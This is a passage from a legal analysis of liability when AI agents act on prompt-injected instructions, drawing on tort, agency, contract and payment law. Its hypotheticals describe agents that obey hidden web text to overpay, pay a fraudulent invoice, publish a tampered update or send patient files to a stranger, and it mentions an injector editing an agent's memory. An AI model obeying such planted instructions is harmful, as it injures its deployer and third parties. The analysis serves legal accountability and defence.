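*Standard Oil v. Anderson* (1909) suggests that a deployer would probably fail if it argued that its agent had come under the stranger's command. Standard Oil supplied a winch and its operator to a separate firm that was loading a ship. The operator took his signals from the other firm's man on deck, lowered a load at the wrong moment and injured one of the firm's workers. The US Supreme Court held that he was still Standard Oil's employee, because in following the signals he was cooperating with the other firm and had not passed under its command. An injected instruction is in some ways similar, since it affects one operation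 and leaves the deployer's general control intact. The deployer still supplies the account, the credentials and the tools, and can still switch the agent off.

The deployer also never agreed to lend its agent to the injector. The doctrine divides responsibility between two businesses that have arranged to share a worker, and both can usually pay damages or insure against them. If tricking a worker made someone that worker's employer, a company would escape liability for its clerk's acts whenever a fraudster deceived the clerk. The deployer is also far better placed than the victim to prevent the injury, and has more reason to do so than the injector.

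The deployer's argument is a little stronger if the injector keeps control for a long time. In the OpenClaw experiment described earlier, an outsider got a document into an agent's memory and could keep editing the instructions in it. Even if a court found that such an injector was the agent's temporary employer, that might not help the deployer. In *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), the English Court of Appeal held two employers vicariously liable for one worker, whose carelessness had flooded a factory, because both were entitled to control what he did. If the injector and the deployer were both liable in this way and the injector were anonymous, the victim would collect from the deployer.

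### *McDonald's v. Ogborn*

The closest human parallel is a series of telephone hoaxes. Between 1994 and 2004, an unknown man posing as a police officer called McDonald's and other fast-food restaurants and persuaded staff to strip-search people, and in some cases to sexually assault them. He succeeded more than thirty times at McDonald's alone, according to *McDonald's Corporation v. Ogborn* (Kentucky Court of Appeals, 2009). The experts at trial agreed that the hoaxes worked because people have a strong instinct to obey perceived authority.

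On 9 April 2004 the caller phoned the McDonald's in Mt. Washington, Kentucky, and told Donna Summers, an assistant manager, that an employee had stolen a purse. Summers thought his description fitted Louise Ogborn, who was eighteen and had just finished a shift. On the caller's instructions, Summers searched Ogborn in the office, took away her clothes and kept her there. A cook who spoke to the caller said the situation was unacceptable and went back to work. Summers then brought in her fiancé, Walter Nix, who did not work for McDonald's, and left him largely alone with Ogborn. He sexually assaulted her at the caller's direction. This went on for more than three hours in all, until a maintenance worker and other employees recognised the fraud.

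Ogborn sued McDonald's, Summers and another manager, Kim Dockery. The jury found McDonald's liable for sexual harassment, false imprisonment, premises liability and negligence. It awarded Ogborn $1,111,312 in compensation and $5 million in punitive damages, and the appeals court upheld both sums. Summers also won a claim against McDonald's for intentional infliction of emotional distress, because the company had left her exposed to being used in a hoax it knew about. She received $100,000 in compensation, and the appeals court cut her punitive damages from $1 million to $400,000.

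McDonald's liability was only partly vicarious. Ogborn accepted that McDonald's could not be vicariously liable for the caller, and the court found it unnecessary to decide whether Nix had been the company's legal agent. The jury found that neither manager had been negligent, so McDonald's was not vicariously liable for an employee's negligence. The court held that McDonald's could still face claims based on its employees' intentional acts. Under Kentucky's civil rights statute, an employer can be vicariously liable when a supervisor uses authority over an employee to create a hostile environment. The false imprisonment claim also depended on the managers' actions, including taking Ogborn's clothes and threatening her with arrest.

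The negligence and premises claims depended on McDonald's own conduct, and the earlier hoaxes were central to both. The company's legal department had documented the calls, so McDonald's had reason to expect another. There was evidence that management had chosen not to warn or train restaurant staff, and that a warning would have kept later hoaxes from succeeding. McDonald's knowledge of the earlier calls also supported the punitive damages. The company had trained its staff to cooperate with the police but had not told them that someone was impersonating the police, and the court thought the evidence showed that it had put its reputation ahead of their safety.

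The facts are close to those an AI deployer could face. A stranger claims authority he does not have, and some workers set up to be cooperative obey him while others refuse. The legal parallel is less complete, because Ogborn could point to two managers who were capable of committing torts, while the patients in the records case can point only to software. The claims about what the company knew and failed to do carry over most easily, because they are negligence claims and do not require an employee.

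The verdict also does not show that such claims usually succeed. McDonald's argued that workers' compensation, a no-fault insurance scheme that normally replaces an employee's right to sue, was Ogborn's only remedy. That argument failed because McDonald's never proved it had the required insurance. The trial judge had also found that Ogborn, who had clocked out before the call, was not acting in the course of her work. An employee who was searched during a shift, and whose employer could prove it was insured, might have been unable to sue. Franchising can be a further obstacle. After a similar hoax at a McDonald's in Hinesville, Georgia, a federal judge in 2005 gave judgment for McDonald's without a trial but allowed part of the claim against the separate company that ran the restaurant. Most victims of an injected agent do not work for the deployer, so workers' compensation would not block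 their claims. They might still struggle to prove that the deployer had been warned as specifically as McDonald's had.

### The UK Taskforce's statement

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, published on 7 July 2026, gives English lawyers a direct answer to whether a deployer can be vicariously liable for AI. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted it after a public consultation. The Ministry of Justice supports the Taskforce, and the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos chairs it (Fountain Court, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). The statement is not law, but English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts (Legal IT Insider, *AI liability clarified*).

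The statement concludes that nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI system does, because an AI system is not a person. Whittaker, a solicitor who belonged to the expert group that advised the drafters, sets out two qualifications in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*.

The first concerns human employees. An employer can be vicariously liable in the ordinary way for a tort an employee commits while using AI. If a developer at the software firm approves the tampered update without looking at it, the firm may be liable for the developer's negligence, provided the developer was careless and owed the machine owners a duty of care. The AI agent's status would not matter, because the claim would be based on the developer's conduct.

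The other qualification concerns non-delegable duties. A business that carefully chooses a competent contractor is ordinarily not liable for the contractor's negligence. In a few relationships, however, the law imposes a duty to see that care is taken, whoever does the work, and the business remains liable if the contractor is careless. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) gives the statement's examples: an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work, a hospital's treatment of its patients, and highway work that endangers road users. If a defect in a diagnostic tool used by an NHS trust harms a patient, the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer, because diagnosis is an integral part of the care it has undertaken to provide.

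The Taskforce added this point after the consultation. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's account of the final statement (2026), the party that owes such a duty is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI. For a patient, that is close to what respondeat superior would have provided, because the patient need not prove that the hospital chose the tool badly or failed to supervise it.

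But such duties are rare. *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) traces the modern test to *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), in which a pupil suffered a brain injury during a swimming lesson that the school had outsourced. The Supreme Court described a claimant who is vulnerable or dependent and in the defendant's care, who has no control over how the defendant performs its duty, and who suffers harm because a third party negligently performed an integral part of that duty. The supplier in the invoice case and the machine owners in the package case meet none of these conditions.

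Injection can also fall outside the *Woodland* test, which requires negligence by the third party who did the work. In the NHS example, that party can be the developer of a defective tool. But an injected agent may have no defect that a careful developer could have removed, since developers do not know how to make a language model ignore every hostile instruction. If the hospital and the developer both took reasonable care, the only wrongdoer is the injector, to whom the hospital delegated nothing. The patient could then rely on the statement's broad wording, but the requirements in *Woodland* favour the hospital.

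The statement covers only non-deliberate harms, which Whittaker describes as situations in which people who did not set out to cause harm may still be liable. A deployer usually does not set out to cause harm, though an injector does, so the deployer's position seems to fall within the statement's scope. As Whittaker summarises the statement's treatment of causation, a deployer will probably not be liable for a bad actor's misuse of a system that posed no obvious danger, but probably will be liable for foreseeable harm that an AI system causes by acting autonomously. An injection involves both a bad actor and an AI system that responds autonomously to what the bad actor wrote, so this treatment could support either result. The conclusion on vicarious liability is unaffected, because it rests on the fact that AI is not a person, whether or not somebody tampered with it.

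### Whether courts should extend the doctrine

Those who would extend respondeat superior to AI rely mostly on the doctrine's purposes. Lior argues that a principal who entrusts a risky activity to a subordinate should in fairness bear the resulting harm. The principal can insure against it and can reduce it by choosing, training and monitoring the subordinate more carefully. The doctrine also lets victims recover when an employee cannot pay, and an AI agent can never pay. Diamantis argues that companies are already automating work to limit their liability, because the rules for holding them responsible date from a time when only people could act for them.

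Kolt makes a narrower claim than these writers, though he is sometimes grouped with them. He uses agency law to analyse the problems AI agents cause but says he is not applying it directly to the agents. In deciding who should pay, he would consider each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it. He finds a useful model in the rule that makes a principal liable for its own negligence in selecting, training or supervising a legal agent. Under that rule, victims would have to prove the principal was at fault, which respondeat superior does not require.

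Critics argue that the doctrine could make matters worse. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Matthew Oliver's warning that liability for a legal agent depends on control, so operators could escape it by failing to control their programs. A deployer that gave its agent broad permissions and never checked its work would then be better off than one that supervised closely. Kolt also quotes Simon Chesterman, who observes that principals are not liable for acts beyond a legal agent's authority, and that the hardest AI cases will be those in which the system has gone beyond the user's direction. Injection cases are of this kind. Diamantis himself later became more cautious. His *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023) tested the available models against criteria that included good outcomes and a realistic prospect of adoption, and found that most failed.

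The critics are right about present law, because two of the four premises fail if a court requires a legal person. The stronger argument for reform is that victims should not lose rights when a business replaces people with machines. Lim and Morgan (2024), in *Tort Law and AI*, argue that tort law should be "tech-impartial", neither encouraging nor discouraging a new technology that creates the same level of risk as the old one.

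Equal treatment would help the victims of injection less than it first appears, though. If a human clerk had paid the thief in the invoice case, the supplier would not normally have had a tort claim against the clerk, so the manufacturer would not have been vicariously liable. The supplier's claim is for the price of the goods. In the package case, a human developer tricked into publishing the tampered update might or might not have been careless. Reform would matter most where an agent does something that would clearly be a tort if a human employee did it, and the employer could not have prevented it by taking reasonable care.

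### The records case

The records case is closest to that description. Suppose a receptionist at the clinic had answered a stranger's ticket by sending back 2,000 patients' files. The receptionist would very probably have been careless, and answering tickets was the receptionist's job. The clinic would be vicariously liable, even if its training had been excellent, provided the patients had suffered a kind of loss that negligence law recognises.

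If the receptionist is replaced with an AI assistant, the claim fails in England on the Taskforce's reasoning, and a US court following the *Restatement* would probably reject it too. A court willing to treat the assistant as an employee would still have to decide whether it acted within the scope of its employment, and should find for the patients on that question. The assistant was answering a ticket with the access the clinic had given it, the clinic had not lent the assistant to anyone, and a receptionist who was tricked would still have been acting within the scope of the job.

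English patients could also argue that the clinic owed them a non-delegable duty. They depend on the clinic and have no say in how it stores their files, which fits part of the *Woodland* test. But the duty concerns the care a hospital undertakes to provide, and the Taskforce's examples involve safety and treatment. The patients would have to persuade a court that keeping records confidential is an integral part of that care. They would have a better chance if the leak had disrupted someone's treatment than if it had caused only embarrassment or fraud.

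The patients may have a stronger case if they treat the assistant as the clinic's tool. In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), the English High Court rejected a claim for misuse of private information against a retailer whose systems outsiders had hacked. The tort requires the defendant to do something with the information, and the retailer had only failed to keep the hackers out. The clinic's assistant, by contrast, opened the files and sent them. If the law attributes those acts to the clinic, the patients can argue that the clinic itself disclosed their records. The clinic would answer that it was a victim of the injector, just as the retailer was a victim of the hackers. No English court has yet had to decide between these arguments.

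The patients could also look for a human employee who made the leak possible. For example, an administrator may have given the assistant access to every file when it needed only appointment times. If that was careless, the clinic could be vicariously liable for the administrator under the Taskforce's first qualification. The patients would then have to prove carelessness, but by that employee rather than by the clinic's management.

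## Contracts and payments made on injected instructions

The supplier in the invoice case has a contract claim for the price of its goods. An agent following injected instructions can also make contracts that its deployer never wanted, for example by ordering goods at an absurd price. The outcome in both situations depends largely on what the other side knew and which side could have caught the problem.

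### Actual authority, apparent authority and ratification

A legal agent can bind a principal with actual or apparent authority. Under § 2.01 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a legal agent has actual authority for an act if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it done. This includes implied authority to fill gaps in the instructions. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a legal agent who may spend up to $100 on overnight delivery. The agent can reasonably choose a $95 courier over a $75 one, but an agent who spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50.

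Software has no reasonable belief for a court to examine. Even if the court imagined a human in the software's place, a stranger's hidden text would not create actual authority, because actual authority must come from the principal.

Apparent authority under § 2.03 requires that the outsider reasonably believe someone has authority to act for the principal, and that the belief be traceable to the principal's own words or conduct. A company that gives its purchasing agent a company email address and pays for its orders month after month gives sellers good reason to believe the next order is authorized. Because the *Restatement* treats software as a tool, a seller's simpler argument would be that the order was the company's own act. Neither argument helps a seller who knows about the injection, because that seller cannot reasonably believe the company authorized the order.

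Ratification is approval after the fact. A principal can ratify an unauthorised act expressly or through conduct that implies consent, but ordinarily must know the material facts (§ 4.06) and cannot approve only the favourable part (§ 4.07). A buyer that discovers the injection and then uses the goods will struggle to avoid paying for them. The result is similar under sales law, even if the AI agent is only a tool. Under § 2-607 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model statute on sales and payments that US states have enacted with variations, a buyer who accepts goods must pay the contract rate.

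Some businesses choose to honour their software's mistakes. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) mention a company founder who honoured the wrong prices an AI tool had quoted to customers. They argue against applying agency law directly to AI agents and propose using it instead as a list of harms for software designers to prevent.

### Electronic agents in US law

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999) is a model statute that covers contracts made by machines. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act applies when the parties have agreed, even informally, to deal electronically. Section 2 defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic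 records without human review. A purchasing agent built on a language model fits that definition.

Under § 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about their actions or reviewed the terms. According to the official comments, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. An order can therefore bind a deployer even if nobody at the company meant to place it.

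Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was "the act of the person". According to the comments, this includes what the person's electronic agent does, because the agent is a tool, as when a computer issues a purchase order once stock information falls within set parameters. The comments also note that a company might claim a hacker intervened, and that the other side might need evidence from a security procedure to rebut this.

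An injected order partly resembles both situations. A hacker who logs in with a stolen password and types an order is plainly not the company, but an injector gets the company's own program to write the order and send it from the usual account, which is closer to the stock computer. The deployer can reply that the stock computer stayed within its parameters and the injected agent did not, which is more convincing if the deployer had given the agent a spending limit.

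The drafters assumed that electronic agents would act only within their preset programming. They foresaw that artificial intelligence might change this and left courts free to interpret the definition to account for it.

Section 10 deals with changes and errors in transmission. If the parties agreed on a security procedure that would have caught the error, and only one party followed it, that party can avoid the effect of the erroneous record. For example, a buyer and seller could agree to confirm every order above $10,000 by telephone. Another rule lets an individual undo a typing mistake made while dealing with a company's electronic agent, if the agent gave no chance to correct it. That rule doesn't help a company whose own agent made the error.

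An injected order may involve no transmission error, since the seller receives exactly what the agent sent. The parties' contract and the general law of mistake govern that case and any other that § 10's specific rules do not cover.

The federal E-SIGN Act adds little. Under § 7001(h) of the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, provided the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Congress did not define when an action is attributable, so other law must determine whether a deployer is bound by a contract its agent made on injected instructions. A state can also displace the federal rule by adopting the official version of UETA.

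### The UNCITRAL Model Law

The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It has no legal force until a country enacts it, but UNCITRAL's guide (2025) addresses unexpected output in more detail than the US statutes do.

Under article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". A deployer could again argue that the injector was using its system. The relevant factors in the guide include who deployed the system, who controlled its operating parameters and who benefited. The first two point to the deployer, although someone else may have benefited. A court would probably attribute the action to the deployer, particularly as article 7 forbids anyone to deny attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected.

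Article 8 is an optional provision for countries that want a specific rule on unexpected actions. It prevents the other party from relying on an action if two conditions hold:

- the deployer could not reasonably have expected the action; and
- the other party knew, or should have known, that the deployer did not expect it.

The guide extends this provision to output affected by "third-party interference", which seems to cover prompt injection. Under the guide, courts should consider whether the deployer could reasonably have expected the particular action when it happened. A seller might argue that every deployer should expect injection after so many public warnings, but a deployer may know that somebody will try to inject its agent and still have no reason to expect an order at triple the price.

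The condition about the other party's knowledge protects an innocent seller. Under UNCITRAL's general principle, a business that uses an automated system bears the risk of its output. Article 8 makes an exception only when the other party knew or should have known that the business did not expect that output.

### An order for 1,000 units at triple price

Suppose a buyer tells its purchasing agent to restock a part that normally costs $20. Hidden text on a web page makes the agent order 1,000 units at $60 each. The seller's system accepts the order, and the buyer faces a bill for $60,000.

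If the seller planted the hidden text, the buyer should be able to set the contract aside. In the United States, under § 164 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a contract is voidable if a fraudulent misrepresentation induced a party to agree and that party justifiably relied on it. The seller might object that the hidden text was a command rather than a false statement, and that no human relied on it. A court could answer that the seller falsely presented the text as an instruction from the buyer. If the law treats the agent's acceptance as the buyer's own, it can also treat a deception of the agent as a deception of the buyer. English criminal law already accepts a version of this reasoning, since under section 2(5) of the Fraud Act 2006 a person can make a false representation to a machine.

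The buyer could also rely on mistake. The leading decision on mistakes in contracts made by software is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange and had programmed its software to offer Ether at 10 bitcoin each when the exchange had few or no other orders. On 19 April 2017, faults in Quoine's systems forced some customers to buy at that price, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades and B2C2 sued. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that a four-judge majority held Quoine liable.

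Under Singapore's common law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew it. Equity, a body of rules that developed to soften the common law, can make a contract voidable if the other party should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. B2C2's software had no knowledge of its own, so the court examined what its programmer knew from writing the program until the contract was formed. The court asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and was acting to exploit the mistake. The programmer had chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, so Quoine's defence failed.

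A seller who hides an instruction in a web page easily meets the knowledge test, but the buyer's mistake must also concern a term of the contract, at least at common law. The Singapore Court of Appeal thought that Quoine's customers had only made a wrong assumption about how the exchange would work. Similarly, a buyer who trusted its agent to ignore strangers' instructions may have made a wrong assumption about the agent, not about the price. Fraud is therefore the safer argument for the buyer, especially in England, where courts have doubted whether unilateral mistake exists in equity.

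If an outsider planted the text and the seller is innocent, the buyer will probably have to pay. The court in *Quoine* said that when someone accepts an offer because of a third party's lie, the lie does not undo the contract if the party making the offer neither knew of it nor took part in it. The buyer may sue the outsider if it can find them.

US law is slightly more favorable to the buyer. Under § 164, a third party's misrepresentation can make a contract voidable unless an innocent counterparty has already given value or materially relied on the deal. The buyer may therefore be able to cancel if it notices the order within minutes, but probably not once the seller has manufactured the parts.

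The answer also depends on how the triple price arose. If the seller had always listed the part at $60, it had no reason to suspect a mistake from the order. If the listed price was $20 and the agent offered $60, a human salesperson would suspect an error. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), an English court refused to enforce an offer of hare skins because the buyer must have realised that the sellers had quoted the wrong price. A seller who quietly accepts three times its asking price is in a similar position, even if it had nothing to do with the injection. If only the seller's software saw the offer, a court following *Quoine* would look at what the people who programmed or ran the software knew.

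*Quoine* concerned deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. Language models generally do not, so a court may learn little about a particular deal from what the programmer knew. This could matter a great deal if the seller's own AI agent composed the hidden text without being asked to, but it matters less when a human seller wrote it. UNCITRAL considered a rule on how to judge state of mind in automated contracts but left the question to judges.

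### Whether the manufacturer still owes the supplier

A debtor who pays the wrong person still owes the debt, unless the creditor authorised the payment or is responsible for the debtor's mistake. Under that rule, the manufacturer in the invoice case must pay another $80,000. Some US courts have not followed this rule in email fraud cases and have instead placed the loss on whichever party could best have prevented it.

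The main authority is *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), from the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio and Michigan. Don Hinds, a car dealer, bought twenty Ford Explorers from Beau Townsend, another dealer, for about $736,000. A hacker had broken into the email account of Beau Townsend's sales manager. The hacker posed as the manager, asked for payment by wire transfer, and diverted incoming messages that might have exposed the fraud. Don Hinds wired the money to the hacker and collected the cars.

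The trial judge ordered Don Hinds to pay again because Beau Townsend had never received the price. The appeals court found this too simple and sent the case back for a trial on how far each dealer was responsible. It suggested two possible legal grounds. One was mutual mistake, since the dealers had different beliefs about how payment would be made, and a court may allocate the risk of such a mistake reasonably. The other was agency by estoppel, which can make a company liable for an impostor who appeared to have authority because the company was careless. The court cited *Luken v. Buckeye Parking* (1945), in which a teenager posed as the attendant of an unguarded car park and crashed a customer's car, but it was unsure whether Ohio courts still follow that case.

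Two earlier trials show that the facts can favour either side. In *Arrow Truck Sales v. Top Quality Truck & Equipment* (2015), hackers had entered both companies' email accounts. The buyer lost $570,000 because it did not verify a sudden change in the bank details. In *Bile v. RREMC* (2016), the payer did not have to pay a $63,000 settlement twice, because the recipient's lawyer had learned two days earlier that somebody was trying to divert the money and had not warned the other side.

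In the Sixth Circuit's *Schultz Excavating & Asphalt v. Smyrna Ready Mix Concrete, LLC* (2025), a fraudster posing as Schultz persuaded Smyrna to post cheques for $267,658.50 to an unfamiliar company in Florida. Smyrna bore the entire loss because it had not called Schultz to check the change. The trial judge also faulted Schultz's email security, including its shared passwords and use of a Yahoo account, but nobody had proved that these weaknesses let the fraudster in. The appeals court treated *Beau Townsend* as a decision about the need for a trial, not a rule that two careless companies must share the loss.

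The approach remains unsettled. In *Yangtze RR Fasteners Internatl. USA, Inc. v. Ohio Valley Trackwork, Inc* (Ohio Court of Appeals, 2026), a buyer wired $44,806.70 to a fraudster after receiving emails that appeared to come from its supplier's usual address. The trial judge thought the supplier had been better placed to prevent the fraud, partly because several people could use its account. On 21 April, the appeals court reversed the judgment on the contract claim, accepting the supplier's argument that it went against the weight of the evidence. Neither side had called an expert to explain how the fraudster got in. Both Sixth Circuit decisions are also unpublished, which limits their value as precedents.

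How much the manufacturer still owes the supplier can therefore depend on where the invoice came from. If an outsider invented it and sent it from an unrelated address, the supplier did nothing to cause the loss and can demand its $80,000. The manufacturer has a better argument if the supplier's careless security let a hacker send the invoice from the supplier's own mailbox. If a court divided the loss according to fault and found the supplier 25% responsible, it might order the manufacturer to pay another $60,000 instead of the full sum.

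Even then, injection puts the manufacturer in a worse position than ordinary email fraud would. Don Hinds could say that it reasonably believed a message from a familiar address. The manufacturer would find it much harder to defend obeying white text that no person could see and no supplier would ordinarily write. A court would probably also ask whether the manufacturer required a phone call before its agent paid a new account, as Smyrna should have done. If the hidden text only supplied new bank details, the call would probably have stopped the theft.

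### When a bank or card issuer must refund the money

Banks generally have to refund payments that the customer did not authorise. They have much less responsibility for payments that the customer was tricked into authorising. A payment made by an agent following injected instructions is hard to classify, because the customer's own software sent it but no human on the customer's side wanted it.

**US business transfers.** Article 4A of the UCC governs wire transfers between businesses. Under § 4A-202, an order counts as the customer's if the customer authorised it or is bound by it under agency law. An unauthorised order can also count if the bank followed, in good faith, a commercially reasonable security procedure that the customer had agreed to. To shift the loss to the bank under § 4A-203, the customer must prove that the order came neither from someone it had entrusted with payments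 nor from someone who got into its payment systems or obtained security information from a source it controlled.

The manufacturer would probably fail under these rules. Its agent used valid credentials and would have passed the bank's checks. Even if the manufacturer persuaded a court that it had not authorised the payment, it would probably still fail because the injector reached the bank through the manufacturer's own system.

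Recovering the money from the thief's bank is also difficult. Under § 4A-207, a bank that receives a transfer may rely on the account number unless it knows that the name and number belong to different people. In *Studco Building Systems v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union* (2025), a company lost more than $550,000 after fraudsters emailed it false bank details. The company won a judgment against the credit union that received the money, but a federal appeals court overturned it because the company had not proved that the credit union actually knew of the mismatch. The manufacturer may have to claim on its crime insurance instead.

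**US consumer payments.** Regulation E covers only personal accounts. It would not help the manufacturer, but it could help someone whose personal AI agent paid a thief. It limits a consumer's liability for an electronic transfer that another person initiated without actual authority and that brought the consumer no benefit. The limit is usually $50 or $500, depending on how quickly the consumer reports a lost card or other means of access, but a consumer who ignores a statement for more than 60 days can lose more. Carelessness does not raise the limit, so the rule is far more generous than the email fraud cases.

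The consumer would argue that the injector initiated the transfer by taking control of the agent. The bank would answer that the consumer had given the agent access to the account and that the agent, acting as the consumer's tool, sent the money. Each side can point to the regulation's wording, which excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave a means of access, but an AI agent is not a person.

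The Truth in Lending Act caps a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. A use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. A shop that received valid card details from the customer's usual shopping agent could argue that the customer had created apparent authority. The customer would have a stronger case for the cap if whoever injected the instructions had copied the card number and used it elsewhere.

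Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank must ordinarily refund a payment the customer did not consent to. A customer who did consent gets little help from *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that a bank must normally carry out a customer's clear instruction, even if a fraudster deceived the customer into giving it.

A separate scheme covers many of these deceptions. Since 7 October 2024, UK payment firms have had to reimburse victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending money. The scheme covers only consumers, very small businesses and small charities, so most manufacturers are too large to qualify. The sending and receiving firms split the cost, up to £85,000 a claim. Victims can lose protection if they were grossly negligent.

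The scheme also assumes that the fraudster deceived the customer. If the fraudster deceived only the customer's AI agent, a bank could argue that the scheme does not apply. But if nobody deceived the customer and the customer never agreed to the payment, the payment starts to look unauthorised, and the bank could have to refund it under the 2017 regulations. To avoid paying under either the scheme or the regulations, the bank would have to argue that the customer consented to whatever the agent did, including payments made on a stranger's orders.

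### New rules for purchases by agents

Rules written specifically for automated purchases are still developing. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, May 2026) is a working draft of terms that businesses could include in their contracts. It was prepared for the European Law Institute, in collaboration with UNCITRAL, but the institute had not approved it. Such terms could settle in advance how two companies treat a deceived agent's order, but they would not bind a bank or a seller that had not agreed to them.

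Payment companies have concentrated on recording what the user allowed. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, a user can digitally sign a "mandate" that sets out what an agent may buy. If the mandate allowed 1,000 units at no more than $25 each, an order at $60 would exceed it, and a seller who could read the mandate would have no good reason to accept. The record is less useful when an injected instruction stays within the mandate's limits. An agent that buys from a fraudulent shop for $24 a unit appears to have done what the user approved, and the signed mandate may help the bank or seller more than the user.

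## What reasonable care requires of a deployer

Victims who have no contract with the deployer and cannot identify a careless employee will usually have to prove negligence. They must show that the deployer owed them a duty of care, that it was less careful than a reasonable person in its position, that this caused their loss, and that the loss was foreseeable. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* defends negligence as the main basis for US tort claims over AI. Most earlier scholars preferred other rules, but Ramakrishnan thinks negligence suits general-purpose models better because it is flexible and takes account of an activity's benefits to others as well as its dangers. The article is about model developers, but deployers are easier to judge in one respect because they know what their agent is for.

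### When a deployer owes a duty to strangers

In the United States, people generally owe reasonable care to anyone their conduct puts at risk of physical harm. If the tampered update in the package case shut down a hospital's monitors and a patient died, the software firm would struggle to deny that it owed the patient a duty of care.

English judges extend earlier cases by analogy, and they are reluctant to hold anyone liable for failing to stop a third party from doing harm. A deployer would describe an injection as that kind of failure, while the victim would answer that the deployer did the harm itself. In *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2018), officers struggling with a suspected drug dealer knocked over a 76-year-old passer-by. The Supreme Court allowed her claim because the officers had injured her by their own actions and had not merely failed to protect her.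 If the law treats an agent's acts as the deployer's own, a firm whose agent publishes a tampered update is in the same position as the officers.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce ruled out vicarious liability for AI but was more receptive to a duty of care. In its example, reported in A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a radiologist owes the patient the same duty whether or not software helps to read the scan. The Taskforce thought the developer of a general-purpose model would be unlikely to owe a duty for uses it could not foresee. Claims are therefore more likely against application developers and deployers.

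Someone who creates a "source of danger" may also have to guard against others misusing it. The Taskforce thought it "not impossible" that this could apply to a party that develops an AI system without suitable safeguards, but expected such cases to be rare, especially for general-purpose systems. A coding agent that reads reports from anyone and can publish software has a narrow purpose, and it is obvious how someone could misuse it. The machine owners would therefore have a better argument than someone suing a model provider.

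They could add that the firm regularly changes the software on their machines. The Taskforce thinks an application developer is more likely to have assumed a duty if it has already sent out updates to deal with risks of harm. A&O Shearman notes that this might discourage developers from sending updates, but thinks the risk of being found careless for leaving a flaw in place probably outweighs that concern.

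### Why purely financial loss is often not recoverable

Pure financial loss is loss that does not result from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. Neither US nor English law imposes a general duty to avoid causing it carelessly. In *Spartan Steel & Alloys v Martin* (1973), contractors digging up a road cut the power to a factory. The English Court of Appeal let the factory recover £368 for the metal that spoiled in its furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal. It refused £1,767 for four more batches the factory could have processed if the power had stayed on.

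Courts give two main reasons for the limit. One careless act can cause financial loss to an enormous number of people, and businesses can often allocate such losses by contract. The second reason applies to the invoice case because the supplier already has a contract claim for its $80,000 and gains little from suing in negligence.

The limit causes more problems in the package case. Owners whose machines physically failed could claim for property damage, but those who only paid a technician to remove the tampered software might have suffered a purely financial loss. Courts have not settled when corrupted data counts as property damage.

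The patients in the records case have lost privacy, and perhaps money to fraud, neither of which negligence law protects well. In *Warren v DSG Retail*, the English High Court rejected the privacy claim described earlier. It also rejected a negligence claim, because data protection law already covered the retailer's duties and the customer's distress was not the kind of damage that negligence requires.

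US courts disagree about liability for leaked data. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), criminals stole the details of about 62,000 current and former employees of a Pennsylvania health system and used them to file false tax returns. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that an employer that collects such data must take reasonable care to protect it, and that the employees could recover financial losses because this duty did not come from a contract. In *Community Bank of Trenton v. Schnuck Markets*, decided the same year, a federal appeals court rejected banks' claims for the cost of replacing customers' cards after hackers broke into a grocery chain, because it thought the contracts linking banks and shops in the card networks should govern. The clinic's patients look more like the employees in *Dittman*, since they gave the clinic their data and had no chance to negotiate its security.

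Ramakrishnan would extend the duty so that developers owe compensation for financial or emotional harm when a model's behavior is closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. An assistant that sends 2,000 medical files to a stranger might meet that description, but to hold a deployer liable on this basis, a court would have to accept the proposal and extend it from developers to deployers.

### Choosing, instructing and supervising the agent

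The rule Kolt finds useful, § 7.05 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, makes principals liable for harm caused by their carelessness in choosing or supervising a legal agent. The victim must prove that carelessness but, unlike under respondeat superior, need not show that the legal agent was acting within the scope of employment.

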